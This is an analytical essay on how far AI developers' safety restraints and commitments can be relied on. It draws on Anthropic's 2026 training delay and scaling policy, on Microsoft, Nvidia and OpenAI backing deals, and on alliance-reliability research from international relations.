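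*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay, and that Amodei expected them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others in recent months.

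Amodei's dates for the delay are vague. A delay from 1 November to 31 January would last 13 weeks, while one from late November to early January could last just over six. An estimate of how much of its lead Anthropic gave up could therefore be wrong by a factor of two because of the dates alone.

Anthropic had disclosed a delay earlier, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining a new frontier model to strengthen its protection against theft of the model's weights. This is almost certainly the same delay that Amodei's essay describes, although the press accounts of the filing give only theft as the reason and the essay adds alignment.

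The reason for a delay matters when judging sincerity, because even a company with no interest in public safety wants to stop competitors from stealing its most valuable product. Preventing theft also protects the public, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards, but the delay is weaker evidence of restraint to the extent that Anthropic was protecting its own property. Alignment work may also have commercial uses, but delaying an entire model for it would suggest a stronger concern with safety.

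Freedom Bunker reproduces a post accusing Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting this as "heroic moral restraint". Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors before November began, so it did not invent the story after missing the date. It could still have realized in October that it would be late. But a false explanation in a prospectus can bring legal liability, and for this reason even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

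### How expensive was it?

If a lead of "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues that Anthropic's other sacrifices should also count, especially moving researchers to safety work. These moves may well be better evidence of restraint than the delay, because the company loses the researchers' work on new capabilities for as long as they stay in safety work, and hundreds of colleagues would notice if they quietly went back.

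Tech Trenches argues the opposite, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading on 19 November. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, in which case it would have given up almost nothing.

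The product releases don't contradict Anthropic's call for slower progress as much as they seem to. The call concerned future models, and the company could delay the next one while still selling those it had finished. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." The releases do limit how much a delay would cost Anthropic, though, because its current revenue was never at risk.

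Anthropic's revenue allows a very rough estimate of what delaying a model costs. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts that revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. If a new model raised sales by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $0.4 billion at that rate. This leaves out the company's rapid growth and any customers who switch to a rival, a loss that could be serious if the rival took the lead in that time. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

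The share price is weak evidence of the cost. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei published the essay. But investors had known about the delay since October, so the price should already have reflected it. Tech Trenches itself points out that the index provider MSCI was also adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced funds that track them to buy.

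Tech Trenches also finds it suspicious that AI developers' warnings keep coinciding with product launches and share sales, although it admits it cannot prove the timing was deliberate. Between 22 September and 19 November, Anthropic released several models, filed its prospectus and listed its shares, mostly within two or three weeks of one another, so almost anything it announced that autumn would have come close to one of these events. Anthropic also disclosed the delay among 94 pages of risk factors and published the essay only after the share sale, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to use the delay to sell shares.

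Amodei writes that Anthropic improves the industry because its responsible practices attract recruits, and sometimes customers and journalists, and competitors then copy those practices. If he is right, Anthropic's improved reputation makes up for part of what it gives up through restraint. This is good for the public, because it gives developers a selfish reason to behave well. But an insincere developer would have the same reason, so restraint is weaker evidence of good motives.

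Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has also compared how Anthropic addresses different audiences. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and did not intend to slow down alone. A company has a motive to minimize the sacrifices restraint requires when selling shares and to emphasize them when asking for new laws. In a later piece, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term setbacks and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

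Employees are probably the best safeguard against an entirely fake delay. Jacob Young, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, expects that someone would expose it. A third commenter, Afterimage, thinks Anthropic would gain too little from faking a delay now to risk its reputation, but might fake one if it were within months of building an AI far more capable than people. These arguments make an outright lie unlikely, but they do less to rule out a real delay that required little sacrifice from Anthropic, because employees would have nothing to expose.

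If 20 per cent of insincere developers would announce such a delay because it is hard to check and requires little sacrifice, instead of the 10 per cent assumed above, the probability of sincerity would rise only from 0.4 to 0.5. A planner who needed 0.75 before relying on the developer should not change plans under either assumption.

A small sacrifice also doesn't show that a developer would make a large one. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A six-week delay is some evidence that safety can affect the company's schedule, but stopping would mean giving up most of its business. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognize when the company should stop.

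### What the delay and the wait achieve

A delay can set a developer back and still do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues during those weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The result is consistent with Amodei's claim that Anthropic will fail to recover most of the lost time, since he was referring to the schedule for its next model, not to when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

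Lifland expects more from Anthropic's new waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and exempts safety work. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

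The wait recurs with every important model, which increases its effect and makes it an installment cost. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. He would prefer a longer wait.

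Today the 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic's research only slightly, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the extra speed of the new one. If the new model makes research 10 per cent faster, they lose the equivalent of 1.4 days' work at the old pace. If it doubles the speed of research, they lose 14 days' work, and shortening the wait becomes much more tempting. Anthropic will therefore find the rule hardest to keep when its models contribute most to building their successors, which is when the rule is most needed.

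Anthropic could also easily break the rule unnoticed. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work, which may use the new model at once, and capabilities work, which may not. Much research plausibly serves both purposes. The blog also complains that Anthropic has not promised to publish a record of which jobs use a new model during the 14 days. Outsiders could check such a record, though they would still have to judge which jobs counted as safety work.

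Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and has limited internal use of one model until it completes more tests. Outsiders can easily see whether a model is on sale, but not whether Anthropic has one ready to sell. Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI who say both companies have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. If so, the hold could be costing Anthropic a good deal. But Anthropic had released its latest models only three weeks before the essay, so customers had not yet waited unusually long for the next one.

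## Unconditional backing from investors, suppliers and governments

Anthropic bore most of the cost of its own delays. By contrast, a company that promises to back another takes on costs that the other largely controls, and the promise may change how the other behaves. Anyone planning around such support has to judge both whether the backer will deliver and what the supported company will do once it feels sure of help. Political scientists have studied the same problem in military alliances, where records go back two centuries.

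### Germany's assurance to Austria-Hungary

The usual example of unconditional backing is the "blank cheque" that Germany gave Austria-Hungary in July 1914. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb nationalist had killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A week later Austria-Hungary asked Germany for support against Serbia, and by 6 July Germany had promised it, even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary then sent Serbia an ultimatum written to be unacceptable. Serbia agreed to most of the demands, but Germany did not press its ally to settle, and Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July. A week later Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

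Germany had promised Austria-Hungary less in its treaties than it did in July 1914. Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, points out that the Triple Alliance of 1882, between Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, covered only unprovoked attacks and left each member to judge whether its ally had provoked one. Italy used that freedom to stay neutral in 1914. Germany gave it up when it promised to back Austria-Hungary before seeing the ultimatum to Serbia.

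Historians disagree about how much German leaders wanted war. If they did want it, they were using their ally as much as emboldening it, and the case is weaker evidence about unconditional promises than people usually assume. Critics have also blamed the war on British vagueness. Benson's *Constructing International Security* notes that Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign minister, would not promise Germany neutrality or give new guarantees to France and Russia.

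### Abandonment, entrapment and moral hazard

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes how a state in an alliance fears both abandonment, in which its ally stays out when war comes, and entrapment, in which its ally drags it into a war it doesn't want. A firmer promise eases the ally's fear of abandonment but raises the promiser's risk of entrapment. In later work, Snyder argued that states afraid of entrapment bargain for flexible or ambiguous terms, while those afraid of abandonment want firm and clear ones. The side with better alternatives usually gets more of what it wants. Investors and start-ups have the same conflict when they negotiate who may withdraw and when.

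Entrapment often results from moral hazard. *Time Consistency and Entrapment* (Benson, 2012), a chapter of the same book, describes moral hazard as the boldness of someone whom others protect from the risks of their own actions. Suppose a data centre is equally likely to gain a developer 10 or lose it 14. The project loses 2 on average, so the developer turns it down. If an investor guarantees to cover half of any loss, the developer gains 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 on average, so it builds. The investor loses 3.5 on average, and the two together still lose 2.

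If the investor takes half of the gain as well as half of the loss, the developer's average result is 2.5 − 3.5 = −1, so it turns the project down, as it would have done alone. An investor who owns shares therefore creates less moral hazard than one who guarantees debts, at least when the investor's share of the gains is as large as its share of the losses.

### When boldness prevents a fight

Moral hazard can also be useful. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, treat an alliance as an insurance policy that provides aid in the event of war. Some treaties resembled such a policy. In 1656 Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses if France came under attack, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return. This kind of promise makes the protected state more willing to fight, which may deter an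 attacker who knows about it.

In their model, a challenger decides whether to threaten a target. If threatened, the target must either give up what the challenger demands or fight. Suppose the target holds something worth 1 and the challenger demands 0.6. In a war, the challenger would win everything with probability 0.3 and bear a cost of 0.5, so a war is worth −0.2 to it. Only the target knows its own cost of fighting, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without an ally, the target fights if that cost is below 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. It therefore gives in 70 per cent of the time, and a threat is worth 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36 to the challenger.

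| Ally's promised aid | Chance that the target fights | Value of a threat to the challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.36 | Threat; war 30% of the time |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.12 | Threat; war 60% of the time |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.04 | No threat and no war |

The ally does worst by promising a moderate amount of aid. Aid of 0.3 doubles the risk of war without preventing the threat, and the ally has to provide the aid whenever war comes. Aid of 0.5 makes the target so likely to fight that the challenger makes no threat, so the ally never has to provide it. Benson and colleagues call the savings from the avoided conflict a "deterrence surplus", which the allies can divide between them.

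This works only if the challenger would rather have no war. If its losses from war were only 0.1, fighting would be worth 0.2 to it, and it would threaten the target whatever the ally promised. Aid of 0.5 would then raise the chance of war from 30 to 80 per cent. Benson and colleagues find that two countries that both face such a challenger will not form an alliance. If an alliance can protect only one of them, that country will promise to help the other in exchange, and only that country should expect to have to give help.

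In the model, the aid always arrives and only the challenger can start a crisis. In 1914 the supported party started the crisis, and unconditional backing seems to be most dangerous in such cases. Benson sorted alliances from 1816 to 2000 by what triggers the obligation to help and by whether they aim to deter an adversary from changing the status quo or to compel it to make changes. Unconditional alliances to compel were only about 10 per cent of the total, but their members were 249 per cent more likely to start a conflict, or about three and a half times as likely. The Pact of Steel of 1939, in which Germany and Italy promised each other all their forces in any war, was one such alliance.

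In 1832, Britain and France also allied to compel another country, but they agreed to expel Dutch troops from Belgium only if the Netherlands refused to withdraw them. Benson found no discernible link between this kind of conditional alliance and conflict. Alliances that promised help only after an adversary attacked were associated with an 18 per cent lower chance that an outsider would start a conflict with a member. Other deterrent alliances did not deter violence, and those that allowed members to strike first could increase it.

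These are correlations, and the 249 per cent probably overstates the promises' effect, since governments planning a war look for partners who will support them in anything. The 18 per cent is also fairly modest. Still, the pattern supports making help depend on what others do to the supported party, because that party then can't trigger the help simply by behaving badly.

### How often allies keep their promises

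Estimates of how often allies honoured their commitments in war vary widely. Storm (2023) reviews them in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Early studies measured only how often states joined their allies' wars. Sabrosky found that they did in 27 per cent of cases (though Storm also gives 20 per cent for his study), and Siverson and King found 23 per cent.

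*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) counted a commitment as honoured if the ally did what the treaty's text required, which might only be to stay neutral. Many treaties applied only to certain adversaries or regions, and many did not require anyone to fight. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) applied the same approach to a longer period. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) updated the data and tried several sets of rules.

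| Count | Wars covered | What the ally had to do | Commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Join the war | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | What the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | What the treaty required | 50% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Several definitions | About two-thirds |

Most of the jump from 27 to 74.5 per cent comes from reading the text. For example, when India attacked Pakistan in 1971, the United States had promised under the South-East Asian treaty to defend Pakistan only against communist aggression, so that treaty did not oblige it to help. A crude count would record a broken promise. (The United States also had a separate agreement with Pakistan, which did cover the war.)

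The later fall to 50 per cent comes from the wars after 1945. Storm reports that allies honoured defence pacts in 41.18 per cent of Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's cases overall. Storm also gives a figure of 13.95 per cent, which can only refer to the period after 1945 and would mean 6 of 43 cases. This implies that allies honoured their pacts in about 36 of the 59 earlier cases, or 61 per cent.

Storm doubts that modern allies are as unreliable as this suggests. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as having joined a war only if it lost at least 100 people in battle or sent at least 1,000 troops, so weapons, bases and diplomatic support don't count. In most American treaties of the period, the United States promises only to "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its constitutional processes. The 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador counts as two American failures because the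 United States had promised to defend both countries, though it could not have fought for one without fighting against the other.

The other difficulty is that an alliance that deters attack may never appear in the data. Only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a war that met the criteria, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are completely reliable and 20 are worthless. If adversaries attack 5 per cent of the reliable ones and half of the worthless ones, 14 alliances are tested and only 4 pass, so the observed reliability rate is 29 per cent when the true rate is 80 per cent.

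Parties can also look reliable because their promises haven't been tested. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies look like better allies mainly because they are in peaceful surroundings and seldom have to keep their commitments. Chiba and colleagues agree that reliability fell after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but they trace the lower figure for those alliances to a small number of closely related cases. None of these percentages would be a sensible estimate for a promise between AI companies. The most useful lesson is to establish what the text requires, and of whom, before deciding whether anybody broke it.

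### What Microsoft promised OpenAI

If a promise of support is in a signed contract, the supported company can sue if the backer breaks it. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree on, and usually leaves both free to withdraw. A public assurance usually isn't legally enforceable, so whether it is kept depends on the backer's interests and reputation.

Microsoft has supported OpenAI through contracts and assurances. It first invested $1 billion in 2019. In January 2023 it announced a further investment over several years, which the press reported as $10 billion, with Microsoft's Azure as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By September 2025, according to its quarterly report, Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had committed.

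The terms attached to the money proved much less durable. In January 2025 the companies replaced Azure's exclusivity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. After the deal, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion. An amendment in April 2026 made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

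Neither company broke a contract, because both agreed to the changes. But a business that had chosen Azure in 2023 because no other large cloud sold OpenAI's models lost that reason within about three years. Outsiders who rely on an agreement between two companies generally have no say when it is rewritten, so they need to consider whether the companies will still want it.

The October 2025 agreement also changed who decides whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would end some of Microsoft's rights. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Its board originally had the power to declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts now has to verify the claim, so OpenAI can no longer release itself from an obligation on its own judgement. Italy released itself in this way in 1914, when it stayed neutral on the grounds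 that its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary was defensive and Austria-Hungary was the aggressor.

Microsoft's most influential promise to people at OpenAI was informal. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft announced that it would hire him and colleagues who joined him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them all of jobs. Within days, the board agreed to reinstate Altman.

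The employees were in the position of the target in Benson and colleagues' model. Microsoft's offer meant they had much less to lose by fighting the board, so their threat to leave became believable, and Microsoft never had to hire them. The offer was credible without a contract because Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models and needed the people who made them. But if the board was right to dismiss Altman, Microsoft's backing helped his supporters defeat a check on the company.

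### Nvidia's letter of intent

In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The money would arrive in stages, about $10 billion per gigawatt, as OpenAI put at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems into operation. The companies said they hoped to settle the details within weeks.

Nvidia and OpenAI had not signed a final agreement by December 2025, and Nvidia warned its investors that there might never be one. Early in 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the $100 billion had never been a commitment. Nvidia then agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's next funding round. In March, Huang said Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100 billion, because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

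Nvidia therefore broke no promise, and $30 billion is a great deal of support. But a data-centre builder that had planned on the announced maximum would have overestimated the money by a factor of more than three. "Up to" set a maximum but no minimum, and "intends" left the decision for later. The letter was poor evidence of how much Nvidia would pay, though a planner could reasonably have treated it as good evidence that Nvidia wanted OpenAI to grow, since OpenAI would spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips.

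The proposed stages would have protected Nvidia from paying for systems that OpenAI never installed, but they would not have encouraged caution, because OpenAI would have earned each payment by building more. OpenAI would still have had to find most of the money elsewhere, because Huang had put the cost of a gigawatt at $50–60 billion and Nvidia's $10 billion would have covered at most a fifth of that.

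### Promises of compute and assistance

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate 20 per cent of the computing capacity it had "secured to date" to a new team, which would work for four years on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing capacity. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for capacity and never provided close to 20 per cent.

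The promise is smaller than it sounds because it refers to the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would stay fixed while the company grew. If OpenAI's total capacity doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5 per cent of it after three years. The promise also does not specify whether the team would get a fifth of the 2023 capacity in each of the four years, or a fifth of one year's capacity spread over all four, which would be 5 per cent a year. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI probably fell short of even the smaller amount, but it published no figures that would settle the question.

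A team inside a company has little power to enforce such a promise. It can't sue its employer, and it can hardly buy billions of dollars' worth of chips from someone else. The temptation to break the promise grew with demand for ChatGPT, because paying customers could use the same chips. Leike and Sutskever could resign, and Leike's public complaint did OpenAI some damage, but this penalty came after the fact and got the team no computing capacity.

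In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter says that OpenAI will work out the specifics case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met these conditions, and no agreement to assist one has become public.

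OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, close to success and ahead of OpenAI. In a close race, these conditions may never all hold at once. If a rival has a 55 per cent chance of success within two years and OpenAI is a few months behind, OpenAI's own chance is probably similar, so it can say that nobody is about to succeed before it does. The promise to stop competing is also hardest to keep when the conditions are met, because OpenAI would have to give up just as success came within reach, and its investors would have put in their money expecting it to win.

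An observer therefore cannot call the Charter's promise broken, but should rely on it very little when planning. If rivals did believe the promise, it could even create some moral hazard, because OpenAI's help would go to whichever careful project got close to AGI first. A developer could win that help by moving faster, as long as OpenAI still considered it careful.

### When a customer joins a rival

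A supplier may stop serving a customer because the customer has a new owner, even if the supplier has invested in that customer. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026), OpenAI said it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a widely used tool for writing software. SpaceX also owns xAI, one of OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement. Its start-up fund had led an early investment in Cursor's maker in 2023.

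Anthropic had acted similarly in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another coding tool. The chief executive complained that Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. The purchase later fell through. Both suppliers acted understandably, since few companies want to help a competitor sell its products, and a customer looking for a buyer should expect its suppliers to react.

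The length of the notice matters a lot to anyone relying on a supplier. The software company in the earlier example, with 2 to gain and 6 to lose, needed a probability of 0.75. If 76 days gave it time to move its customers to another model and cut its loss to 2, it would need only 0.5. Cursor already offered models from several developers, so it had less to lose than a company that had written all its software for one developer's models. A guaranteed notice period is much easier for a supplier to promise than permanent access, and probably easier to believe.

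### What keeps a backer from leaving

Microsoft has a reason to stay with OpenAI because its shares in the company would lose value if OpenAI failed. The $11.6 billion it has already paid is a sunk cost and gives it no reason to stay. At the October 2025 valuation, if Microsoft's departure reduced OpenAI's value by a fifth, Microsoft would lose about $27 billion on paper, so it would leave only if it gained more than that by leaving.

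In November 2023, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and had no comparable models of its own. Each company would have suffered badly without the other, which made Microsoft's support easy to believe. But depending on a single backer is risky for the supported party. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* notes that relying on an ally can lead a state to spend less on its own defence, which leaves it worse off if the ally doesn't help.

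Microsoft and OpenAI have since found alternatives to each other. Microsoft began offering Anthropic's models in its own products and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, while OpenAI signed large contracts with other cloud providers, including one with Amazon for $38 billion. As a result, Microsoft's support for OpenAI is less certain, but OpenAI would also lose less without it. Microsoft also faces less risk of entrapment, because it can refuse to pay for a plan it considers reckless without losing its only source of advanced models.

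A company is most likely to become reckless when its backer can't risk withdrawing, especially if the backer shares the losses but not the gains. Governments can easily end up in this position. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI chips. By Altman's estimate, OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing projects over eight years, while its revenue was about $20 billion a year. A federal guarantee would have let lenders charge OpenAI less without making the projects any safer, and taxpayers would have covered part of any losses.

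Friar withdrew the suggestion, and Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so others would replace any that failed. The government's break with Anthropic in 2026 suggests it was willing to do without one of them. Sacks's refusal would be harder to maintain if one developer's failure threatened to bring down its lenders, chip suppliers and data-centre builders. A developer that expected this could borrow more freely, whatever Sacks had said.

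## How developers' stated limits are drawn, tested and changed

Sacks stated a limit when he refused to bail out AI companies, but he did not define a bailout, and a later administration could drop the policy. Developers' limits on their own conduct have similar weaknesses. Each limit has a trigger, a way to measure whether a model has reached it, a promised action, someone who decides when to act, and someone who may rewrite the limit. If any of these fails, the developer can be left free to continue.

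### How a limit at 50 per cent can fail

Suppose a developer promises to stop training any model capable of serious cyberattacks, and counts a model as capable if it scores at least 50 per cent on a set of hacking tasks. Its new model scores 48 per cent, with a margin of error of 5 points.

The trigger may not track danger well. If the tasks involve small practice networks, a model that scores 60 could pose no threat to a bank, while one that scores 40 could still excel at the one kind of attack that matters.

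Even if the tasks are good, uncertainty in the measurement means that developers can apply the same published limit of 50 in different ways. The model's true score could be anywhere from 43 to 53. If that 5-point margin is the usual 95 per cent one, there is about a 22 per cent chance that the true score is above 50. A developer that goes by the measured score will continue training. If it has to rule out a true score of 50, it must stop, because the measured score would have to be below 45. If it stops only when it is sure the model has passed the limit, it can continue until the measured score is above 55.

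Repeated testing makes the problem worse. If the limit is 50, a model with a true score of 51 has about a 35 per cent chance of scoring below 50 on a single run, but a 72 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three runs. A developer that can choose which run counts can therefore usually clear this model, even though it is over the limit. The developer can also lower the score by giving the model poor tools or little time.

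The promised action may be too vague to check ("take appropriate steps") or too drastic to carry out. A drastic action also gives people a reason to interpret test results leniently. If a score of 50 triggers a six-month pause, everyone whose bonus depends on the release will want to treat 48 as a pass. The decision usually falls to the chief executive, who answers to investors. If the company may rewrite the limit, it can raise the threshold from 50 to 60 before the next test without breaking any promise.

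If the five parts fail independently, each must work about 94 per cent of the time for the whole limit to meet the software company's threshold of 75 per cent. The real requirement is probably a little lower, because failures tend to occur together, as when a company desperate to release a model is tempted to compromise at every stage.

### Sharp lines, small steps and accomplished facts

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station at noon because it stood out. He thought limits in war worked similarly, because each side must recognize the line and expect the other to recognize it too. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he pointed out that two armies can understand "no gas" without negotiating, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

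A threshold of 50 per cent on a capability test is a weak limit, like a wartime rule that allows "some gas" rather than none. Nothing important changes between 49 and 51, so if the developer lets a model through at 52, nobody will expect it to stop at 54. Most capability thresholds have this weakness because models improve gradually. A limit on customers or uses, such as a refusal to sell to arms makers, can be clearer.

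Schelling also described how a child gets round an order to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth a punishment. The political scientist Dan Altman's *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) argues that states in a crisis often look for gaps in each other's red lines instead of simply testing who is more determined. They find gaps most easily when a line is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. In 1948, for example, the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin without attacking anyone. The Western powers then supplied the city by air, which the Soviets could have stopped only by shooting down the planes.

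A state can also take what it wants in one sudden move, a fait accompli, and leave the victim to choose between accepting the loss and starting a fight. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Altman counted 112 such seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a state gave up territory after a public threat.

A series of small steps or a single irreversible act could defeat limits on AI. If each new version of a model scores 2 points higher on a test, each increase may be within the test's margin of error, but the fifth version will score 10 points higher than the original. A developer can detect the total increase by always comparing new models with the last one it assessed fully. Publishing a model's weights is a fait accompli, because a regulator can fine the developer afterwards but cannot recall the copies.

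### Precise and vague limits

When a limit is precise, everyone can see how far they can go without breaking it. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400. This was legal, and the government took a year to write a better rule.

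A vague limit may keep people further away than a precise one, but only if the penalty for crossing it is large enough. Suppose a government will penalize models above some score between 40 and 60, and a developer considers every point in that range equally likely. Each 2-point improvement is worth 1 unit to the developer. At a score of 40, the next improvement has a one-in-ten chance of crossing the line. If the penalty is 15 units, the expected loss is 1.5, so the developer stops at 40. If the penalty is 5 units, the expected loss is 0.5, so the developer keeps going until the score reaches about 50, with an even chance of crossing the line on the way. If the developer knew the line was at 50, it would stop just short of it under either penalty.

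This case for vagueness depends on someone else drawing the line and imposing the penalty. A developer that sets a vague limit for itself also decides what the limit means, so it risks no penalty for guessing wrong. Self-imposed limits should therefore be precise, with a safety margin for measurement error. In the hacking example, the developer could promise to act at 45.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

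Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It matched increasingly capable models to "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each requiring stricter safeguards against misuse and theft than the last. The policy's central promise, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards.

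The promised action was clear, but many of the conditions that would trigger it were not. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

The policy also had an exception that grew over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis published by the research organization GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

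Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a record of every revision.

| Version | Date | Main changes to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Case-by-case arguments replace preset tests; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the research threshold in two; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
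| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the promise to pause |
| 3.1–3.4 | April–July 2026 | Redefine the research and biological thresholds; let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |

Some of these changes corrected faults. For example, Anthropic found that full assessments every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests, so version 2.0 required an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Because improvements accumulate under this rule, a series of small ones also eventually triggers an assessment.

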